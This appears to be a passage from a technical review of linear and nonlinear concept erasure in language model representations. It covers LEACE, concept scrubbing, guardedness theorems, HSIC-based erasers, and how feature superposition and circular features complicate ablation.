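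The difference is largest for concepts with many classes. To erase part of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from one layer of BERT, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tag better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, we cannot attribute its result to part of speech.

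### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession from the same vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The measure of bias was the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons, this is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier identifies as surgeons. After erasure, the gap combined over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap back to 0.158, while accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

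The theorem still held after the refit. It guarantees that women and men have the same average score overall, but not within each profession. Much of the first improvement depended on keeping a classifier trained on the original vectors.

### Scrubbing every layer

Later layers can reintroduce an erased concept, so Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They could not fit all the erasers on the original model because each eraser changes the activations that later layers produce.

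Suppose the class averages in the original model differ by (1, 0) at layer 1, and layer 2 adds (0, 1), for a total difference of (1, 1). An eraser fitted to the original layer 2 removes the (1, 1) direction by orthogonal projection. If another eraser has already removed (1, 0) at layer 1, and layer 2 still adds (0, 1), this projection leaves a difference of (−0.5, 0.5), which a linear probe can detect. So the procedure fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, runs the next layer on the erased activations, fits and applies an eraser to the output, and repeats this through the last layer.

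The main experiment scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. Each eraser used about four million tokens, tagged by a separate language tool. SAL, like Mean Projection, removes the right directions with an orthogonal projection. The "random" control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The numbers are the models' prediction loss in bits per byte, and lower is better.

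| Model | Unchanged | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

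Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance, because SAL damages other features more.

The LEACE figures are probably too high as well. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part of speech should do better than that. The random control shows that removing 17 dimensions is harmless in itself, but 17 random dimensions out of thousands contain little of what the model uses. The control cannot separate the loss of part of speech from the loss of everything that correlates with it, such as which word the token is.

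Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on narrower concepts. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed grammatical information from a small transformer they had trained from scratch to translate sentences or turn them into logical formulas. They first pruned it to a subnetwork that correctly handled over 90% of sentences with one unfamiliar structure. Scrubbing either phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies reduced that accuracy to nearly zero, except when they scrubbed dependencies in the translation task. They conclude that the subnetwork uses grammar but also a non-compositional method.

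### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns averages over a whole population, while a developer has only a sample. Guardedness is exact on the sample used for fitting, so a linear probe trained and tested on that sample will not detect the concept, however badly the eraser works on other data. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased facial attributes from the outputs of four image models. They then measured a linear probe's AUROC, which is how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance. The AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces.

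They also estimated how this error depends on the amount of data. If an eraser uses n examples with d dimensions, of which a share p are positive, the squared difference that remains between the class averages, in whitened coordinates, is roughly

    (d − 1) / (n · p(1 − p))

The estimate applies when the concept is strong, regardless of how strong. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 balanced examples, the estimated maximum AUROC is about 0.82. With a million examples, it falls to about 0.54. Real probes score lower because they have to estimate the remaining direction from their own data.

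The guarantee also requires that inputs come from the same population used to fit the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues state this assumption for INLP, and it applies to LEACE too. A change of topic, language or prompt format can move the class averages apart again. This is a serious restriction for safety, because someone trying to misuse a model chooses the prompts.

Fitting also requires labels, and the eraser removes whatever correlates with them, however weakly, including any systematic labelling errors. LEACE also works for concepts with continuous values, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the concept has as many dimensions as the activation and the cross-covariance matrix is invertible. Only the zero matrix sends every column of an invertible matrix to zero, so LEACE deletes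 the entire activation, even if some of the covariances are tiny.

The guarantee covers only affine predictors applied directly to the erased activation. Nonlinear predictors can still recover the concept, and so can some predictors that stack one multiclass classifier on another.

### Conflicts with the task

Guardedness is an average over the whole fitted population. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender might be guarded across all biographies but predictable among nurses. He and colleagues later proved that when a concept is associated with the task, no eraser can guard it both overall and within each task class unless it also removes all linear information about the task.

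The main example uses chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for all other images, whether or not a tube is present, would average 0.88 for images with tubes and 0.11 for those without, so it would violate guardedness. Erasing the concept has to distort any useful linear score until its averages for the two groups match.

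LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and the detector became worse at detecting treated cases than untreated ones. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis could still predict whether a patient had a chest tube, with an AUROC of 0.606. Part of this was sampling error, but when He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images that they then attacked, the AUROC was still 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one.

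The alternative, TC-LEACE, uses the same formula but removes the covariance within each diagnosis. In the same test it reduced the two values to 0.502 and 0.483, and on new patients the detector's AUROC was 0.865. But it gives up the overall guarantee, so anyone who can infer the diagnosis can still use it to guess the tube. The benefit depends on a strong association. For pairs of facial attributes, most only weakly associated, the detector's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

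He and colleagues also tested a method that uses each patient's true label when erasing. It subtracts the part of the activation that the label predicts, as in the variant that Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. This gives zero covariance with an even smaller change to the activations. But because the size of the shift depends on the label, the method can add information as well as remove it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear attacker could predict the tube better after this erasure than before any erasure.

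*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which removes the same directions as LEACE but chooses the rest of the projection so that the covariance between the activations and the task label stays exactly the same. The paper also proves that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions for every projection that removes the same directions. The two-feature example shows why. Both (0, x₂) and (0.5x₂, x₂) contain only x₂, so a new classifier can get the same scores from either. LEACE's smaller change therefore matters only when the refit is regularised or the later computation is frozen, as it usually is when a concept is erased from a language model.

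Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of three Llama models. They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on factual cues, as in "waitress", and not on stereotypes, as with "plumber". All the projections largely removed the effect of stereotypes. In the original Llama 2 7B, each unit of factual evidence multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 12.1 with LEACE and to 5.9 with SAL, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE. So even at the last layer, SPLICE changed the model's behaviour despite keeping the covariance exactly the same. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

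Other recent work uses LEACE as one step in a longer procedure. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses it to remove confounders from document embeddings, and notes that the correction may bias similarity scores. LEACE makes the class averages equal but not the class covariances, so *MANCE* applies it first, then removes the two directions in which the covariances differ most, and then starts a nonlinear search. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) transforms the activations to separate the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasers. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, with about the same amount of the concept still detectable.

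## How later computation recovers an erased concept

Activations can linearly guard a concept and still determine it completely. For example, if the activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally likely and the concept is the sign of x₁x₂, the first two are in the positive class and the last two are in the negative class. Both classes average (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the concept. LEACE would not change them, because they have no covariance with the concept to remove.

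Two ReLU units are enough to recover the concept:

    ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1) the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. At (−1, −1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. In the negative class x₁ + x₂ is zero, so both units output 0. The sum of the two outputs is 2 for one class and 0 for the other, so a linear probe after this layer classifies every point correctly. An MLP in a large transformer has thousands of units, which is ample capacity for this computation.

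### Log-linear guardedness

This example needs a hidden layer. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied the case where only a log-linear classifier follows the erasure. A *log-linear* model computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities with a softmax (or its two-class version, the logistic function). Suppose a developer erases gender from a set of vectors, so that no log-linear model can predict it, and then trains a log-linear classifier on them for another task, such as predicting professions. Ravfogel and colleagues examined whether the classifier's predicted labels can reveal gender.

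When there are only two labels, predictors from a restricted family provably cannot reveal an erased concept through the labels they output. These predictors compute a linear score but output only one of two fixed probabilities, say 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the score's sign. A second predictor that receives only the label can keep it, flip it or ignore it, and each of these amounts to a linear threshold on the original vector. So if the label revealed gender, a single predictor from the same family could have predicted gender directly from the vector, which guardedness rules out.

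The four points show why the restriction matters. A classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise, outputs 1 only at (1, 1). An output of 1 therefore always means the positive class, and someone who guesses the concept from the output is right 75% of the time. The theorem does not rule this out because its premise fails here. On these points, the concept is guarded against ordinary log-linear models but not against the restricted family, which can reach 75% accuracy. LEACE provides only the ordinary kind of guardedness, so the theorem does not automatically apply to its output.

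Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version for accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by ε or more, then the label frequencies of any two-label linear classifier differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over both labels. For the four points, the best linear classifier beats chance by 0.25, so the limit is 1. The classifier above reaches this limit because it outputs 1 for half of the positive class and none of the negative class, a difference of 0.5 for each label.

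With more than two labels, the protection disappears. Suppose a softmax classifier has four classes with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The class with the highest score identifies the point's quadrant, which determines the concept. The scores are linear, so their averages are the same whether the concept is positive or negative. The first and third scores, x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, always add up to zero. But the softmax exponentiates them, and the exponentials add up to about 7.5 when the concept is positive and 2 when it is negative.

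If hyperplanes can divide the data into regions so that all points in a region share the same concept value, the general theorem shows that a softmax classifier with one class per region can recover the concept completely. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies with a trained linear projection, then trained a softmax classifier specifically to leak it. Four to eight labels, which were not professions, were enough to recover almost all of the information about gender. In the two-label tests, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less than classifiers trained to leak. A typical later classifier may therefore leak far less than the experiment shows is possible.

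### Why the data-processing inequality does not help

The *data-processing inequality* states that if Y is computed from X alone, then Y has at most as much mutual information with a third variable Z as X has. Erasure would therefore be permanent if it reduced the mutual information between the activation and the concept to zero, but linear guardedness does not require that. In the four-point example, the activation already contains one full bit of information about the concept, and the ReLU layer preserves it.

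What linear guardedness sets to zero is *V-information*, the information that a given family V of predictors can use. It is the difference between two cross-entropies:

    I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest they can achieve when they see it. If V contains the log-linear models, the four points have 0 bits of V-information before the ReLU layer and 1 bit after it. V-information can increase because the layer performs a computation that no predictor in V can perform. *LEACE* similarly cautions that guardedness stops a model from using a concept only if V is expressive enough relative to the model.

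Even the output layer of a language model can recover an erased concept, because its probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which has far more than eight entries. Earlier work, including the INLP paper, had suggested that it could not because the layer is linear. That holds for the token scores, whose averages are the same for both classes, but not for the probabilities. If four tokens had output vectors pointing into the four quadrants, the most likely token would reveal the concept. The model would then take that token as input, so the concept would be in the text from the next step on.

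### Kernelised erasure

An obvious response is to erase nonlinear features as well. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), using *kernels*, functions that give the inner product of two vectors after mapping both into a larger space of features. A degree-2 polynomial kernel includes the product x₁x₂ as a feature, so the concept in the four-point example is a single direction in that space, and a projection can remove it.

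In one experiment on word vectors, researchers trained a projection in a kernel's feature space against a classifier that predicted gender from the projected features. They then trained a small network to produce ordinary vectors with those projected features. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels could predict gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, a classifier using the same kernel as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones.

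The protection did not transfer to most other classifiers. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still predicted gender with 98% accuracy, and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. One of these was the linear kernel, so a single hidden layer can recover gender almost completely from real word vectors after ordinary linear erasure. Combining several kernels did not help.

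Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that projecting in the feature space protects against linear classifiers in that space, but the features can still contain nonlinear patterns. This is the same problem as with the four points, but in a space with more dimensions.

### Matching whole distributions

If the activations have the same distribution in every class, and not just the same average, they are independent of the concept. Their mutual information with the concept is then zero, so by the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from them alone can contain information about it. More recent methods are designed to meet this condition.

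In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train an orthogonal projection to minimise the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the distance between the class averages in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel. This distance is zero only if the classes have identical distributions. In the four-point example, projecting onto the first axis works because x₁ is equally often 1 and −1 in both classes, but it discards x₂ entirely. Strong linear signals were hard to remove by training alone, so the better version of the method applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

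Reducing BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies to 150 dimensions lowered an MLP's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. The method assumes that all the information about the concept lies in a subspace that can be deleted without losing too much other information. It worked less well on tweets, where the concept was the writer's dialect, and did no better there than earlier nonlinear methods.

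Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a neural network. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the vector and of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Training minimises the HSIC between the network's output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original vector and any task labels. Optimising these goals together tends to give poor solutions, so the method works in rounds. After each round, it selects features that have no measured covariance with the concept but high covariance with the content to be kept, and the next round starts from those features.

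In the main comparisons on BERT, Obliviator brought nonlinear probes close to chance, while the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short. With profession labels available, erasing gender from the vectors of a DeepSeek model only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professions, while the same erasure on BERT reduced it much more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy may come from how a particular model entangles the two attributes rather than from an unavoidable link between them. The loss was also larger when they skewed the training data so that dialect and sentiment were correlated.

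In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler design. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. The training loss is

    mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, the code needs to contain only everything else. In the four-point example, z = x₁ is a perfect solution. It is independent of the concept, and the decoder can recover x₂ as c·x₁.

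They proved that if the reconstruction is exact and the code is independent of the concept, no other concept-independent function of the activation retains more information about it:

    I(X; Z) = I(X, C; Z)                    Z is a function of X
            = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C)         chain rule
            = 0 + H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)    Z is independent of C

When reconstruction is exact, the last term is zero and the code keeps H(X | C), the most any such code can retain. For the four points, this is one of the activation's two bits.

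These are the results for gender and profession on BERT's biography vectors. Both Obliviator rows come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
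| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because Simai and colleagues used larger probes than Saillenfest and Lemberger. Still, the autoencoder's 13-point lead over Obliviator with labels is large, especially as the autoencoder used no profession labels. It also did better on the other three language models tested.

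### When independence is only approximate

The theorem of Simai and colleagues assumes independence. It proves that the concept can be erased without any other loss, but not that training erases it. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to codes that meet the theorem's conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce one.

The theory also assumes that the concept and an independent remainder together determine the activation, and that no two combinations give the same activation. In real biographies, gender and profession are not independent. In a simulation that varied the dependence between concept and remainder, probes stayed near chance on the concept, but the code gradually lost the part of the remainder that was tied to the concept. This failure is fairly benign because it makes the code less useful without weakening the erasure.

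Imperfect independence in the code itself is more dangerous. Simai and colleagues prove that a small reconstruction error means a small loss of the remainder, provided the remainder is stably recoverable from the activation. They do not bound how much of the concept leaks when HSIC is small but not zero. The concept can leak completely even when HSIC is tiny. Suppose the encoder in the four-point example outputs x₁ + 0.001c instead of x₁. The outputs are 1.001 and −0.999 for the positive class, and 0.999 and −1.001 for the negative class. All four differ, so a later network can recover the concept perfectly. Yet the squared MMD between the classes, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, is about one millionth.

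Simai and colleagues prove the closely related fact that shrinking a representation drives HSIC towards zero without changing its mutual information with anything. They criticise Obliviator on this basis for using HSIC to measure what it preserves, but the problem applies equally to the erasure term in their own loss. They scale the code to a fixed length before computing HSIC, which prevents uniform shrinking, but the concept can still survive in a small component alongside a large concept-free one. The evidence that the concept is gone therefore comes from probes. Their probes have five hidden layers, and they report the most accurate of three training runs. This is a demanding test, but it can't cover every possible later computation.

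Using such an eraser inside a language model is harder still, because the later layers take ordinary activations as input, not codes. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and the generated text was unusable. Using a larger code and training on more token positions lowered perplexity to 10.9. For their main experiments on reducing toxic text, they instead decoded each code twice, once as toxic and once as non-toxic, and added the difference to the original activation. The text stayed fluent, but the independence theorem does not cover this method because it keeps the original activation.

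They intervened at the final layer because, they report, later attention partly undoes an intervention at an earlier layer by drawing on token positions that the intervention did not modify. This problem applies to every method in this section. Even making the representation at one position fully independent of the concept would not prevent it.

### Is general nonlinear erasure intractable?

*LEACE* conjectures at the end that it is intractable to edit activations nondestructively so that no nonlinear adversary can recover a concept, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The conjecture was motivated partly by the failure of kernelised erasure to transfer and partly by an argument from cryptography. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

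Suppose an activation contains an encrypted message. One bit of the message encodes the concept, the rest is useful, and the later layers have the key in their weights. Someone without the key can delete the whole message, which destroys the useful part, or leave it alone, which leaves the concept. With a well-designed cipher, changing only that one bit would require decrypting the message, which is infeasible under standard assumptions.

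A concept can also be hard to find without encryption. In a 20-coordinate version of the four-point example, each coordinate is randomly 1 or −1, and the concept is the sign of their product. Any 19 coordinates together are independent of the concept, so deleting one coordinate erases it perfectly. This illustrates the exception in the conjecture, since erasure is trivial for someone who knows how the concept arose.

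Someone who doesn't know that the concept is the sign of the product of the coordinates will find almost nothing to erase. If the width of the Gaussian kernel equals the typical distance between two points, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the classes is about 10⁻³², far too small to detect in any feasible sample. An autoencoder that copied its input would therefore seem to satisfy both conditions of the theorem, perfect reconstruction and no measurable dependence. But a later layer with about 20 ReLU units could compute the concept, because the sign of the product depends only on how many coordinates are negative.

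The newer results are consistent with the conjecture, because the theorem of Simai and colleagues describes the form of a perfect code, while the conjecture concerns how hard it is to find one. In the encryption example, a perfect code exists (decrypt the message and drop one bit), but training cannot feasibly find it. The experiments suggest that gender in BERT's vectors is nothing like an encrypted message, since a small network can bring strong probes close to chance while lowering profession accuracy by about six points. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to what is achievable for concepts like this one.

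*LEACE* proposes building erasure into training as a next step if concept scrubbing proves reliable. Belrose and colleagues warn that gradient descent might then bypass the constraint by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways. A finished model's encoding formed without the eraser, but training with the eraser in place would favour any useful encoding that the eraser misses.

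## Superposition and features that are not single directions

Projecting out a concept is simplest when the concept has its own direction. A residual stream with d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Language models appear to store many more features than that, in superposition, so some of their directions must overlap. Ablating one feature can therefore change another at the intervention site, before any nonlinear layer.

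### The Welch bound

The *Welch bound* limits how small the overlaps can be. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n > d, the largest absolute cosine between any two is at least

    √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof uses the n × n matrix of inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least n²/d. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum, and the diagonal contributes n of it, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/d − n. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the expression under the root as a lower limit on the average squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine is at least the average.

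For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.015. But as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, the bound does not show which pair overlaps or how much harm the overlap does. Overlaps also add up when many features are active. A feature's *readout* is the inner product of an activation with the feature's direction. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1, they typically disturb the readout of another feature by about 0.16. If all 100,000 were active, the disturbance would be about 5.

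### Three features in a plane

Place three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ in a plane, at 120° to each other. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, whose size is exactly the Welch bound for n = 3 and d = 2. If only feature 2 is active, then h = w₂ and the three readouts are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Ablating feature 1 gives

    h − (w₁·h)w₁ = w₂ + 0.5w₁

and the readout of feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75. In general, ablating a direction that has cosine c with the active feature lowers that feature's readout from 1 to 1 − c². Feature 1 was not even active here. The projection removed the part of feature 2 that lies along w₁.

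Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(x − 0.8), where x is feature 2's readout. The ablation reduces x by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the output from 0.2 to 0 and removes the whole signal. With a threshold of 0.5, the output would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

A different projection does not solve the problem. An oblique projection can remove w₁ and leave w₂ unchanged, but because the three vectors sum to zero, it must map w₃ to −w₂. This reduces feature 3's readout from 1 to 0.5.

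### How networks tolerate interference

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features f into a shorter vector h = Wf and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the networks stored more features than h had dimensions, with their directions arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other shapes.

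*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one axis, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features unless both are active and cancel. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and treating the other as zero. At p = 0.01, that is 0.0002 against 0.01. But a linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. This is also the worst case for ablation, because projecting out either feature deletes the other.

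When only one feature in the triangle is active, ReLU sets the other two readouts, both −0.5, to zero and recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Networks can tolerate such collisions if they are rare.

A threshold also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks real signals. The threshold of 0.8 removes interference of up to 0.8 on an inactive feature, but an active feature at strength 1 disappears if it loses 0.2, and the ablation removed 0.25. Training can adapt these margins to the interference in ordinary inputs, but it doesn't reward leaving room for an ablation added later.

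### Which vectors have to be orthogonal

So far, we have used the same vector to write a feature and to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses two. The network adds a representation vector *a* when a feature is active, and a linear readout reads the feature with a probe vector *b*. Accurate readouts require each feature's representation vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but the representation vectors can overlap heavily with each other.

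For example, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, yet the probes b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3) recover both features exactly. If only feature 2 is active, directional ablation of a₁ changes the activation from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6). The readout of feature 2 is still 1, but that of feature 1 drops from 0 to −0.8, so later layers receive a strong negative value for a feature that was absent. The oblique projection h − (b₁·h)a₁ avoids this because it subtracts a₁ in proportion to feature 1's own readout, which is zero here.

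If every readout is accurate to within ε, this formula changes the other readouts by at most ε² when feature 1 is inactive and by at most about ε when it is active at strength 1. But a developer has to know which probe the later layers effectively use, and a difference between average activations does not provide that probe.

Garg and colleagues also proved that if up to k features are active at once, a layer's width must grow roughly with k² for linear readouts to be accurate on every such input, but only roughly with k for nonlinear decoding. In both cases the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width, so the main constraint is how many are active together.

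### Computation in superposition

Networks also have to compute new features from the stored ones, which requires more width than storage alone. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks of fixed depth and precision. A layer of width m can store exponentially many on-or-off features, but a network of width m that can be set up to compute any list of "both A and B are active" features can compute at most about m²/log m of them.

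Researchers have disagreed about whether small trained networks compute in superposition. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, attributed the lower loss to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed the features linearly into the target. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

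Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. Under squared error, the network again computed half of the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that networks can learn to compute in superposition, but language models train with a different loss.

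A network that computes this way has to suppress interference while letting real signals through. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* looked for this in six language models by rotating early activations towards chosen directions until a late layer changed substantially. Let x and y be the perturbation's components along two directions, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. The points at which the late layer changed fitted the curve

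    |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, a mixture of the two directions has as much effect as either one of the same size. For random directions, p was about 2. For directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median was 2.3, so an even mixture must be about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The difference is small but consistent across models, and the paper acknowledges that it could reflect a more general robustness. Error correction would be a problem for ablation, because the network would suppress generic disturbances but pass on changes along its own feature directions.

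### Interference in a trained language model

Multiplying the matrices that connect an input token to an output token's score gives a single number, a *virtual weight*. When vectors overlap in the residual stream, some virtual weights connect unrelated tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found that these *interference weights* can be as large as the useful ones, so discarding small weights does not separate the two kinds.

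Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The Welch bound for 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions is 0.06. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but its effect is small because the model's other paths give "utions" low scores. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.3. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful.

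This model contains a lot of interference that other paths suppress. Ablating a direction that those paths depend on could leave some of it unsuppressed. Turner and colleagues removed individual weights rather than directions, so their results do not show how often this happens.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them to overlap so that each helps to reconstruct the others. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports meaningful overlap between related features in language models, based on a small set with human ratings. Ablating one of these features also removes part of the representation of the features it overlaps with.

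### Circular features

Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

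They also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Moving the activation to another day's point on the circle, and setting the rest of the activation to its average, changed the answer. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the activation to points throughout the plane, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

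Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a developer ablates the axis through Monday.

| Day | Position | Remaining coordinate | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | none (centre) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.97 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.43 | Wednesday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.43 | Saturday |
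| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.97 | Saturday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.78 | Saturday |

After the ablation, the remaining coordinate is different for every day, so even a linear classifier with seven outputs can still identify the day. But a network that relies on the angle would confuse Tuesday and Thursday with Wednesday, so the ablation damages the model's use of the concept without removing the information. LEACE would remove both axes, because the averages for the seven days differ along both.

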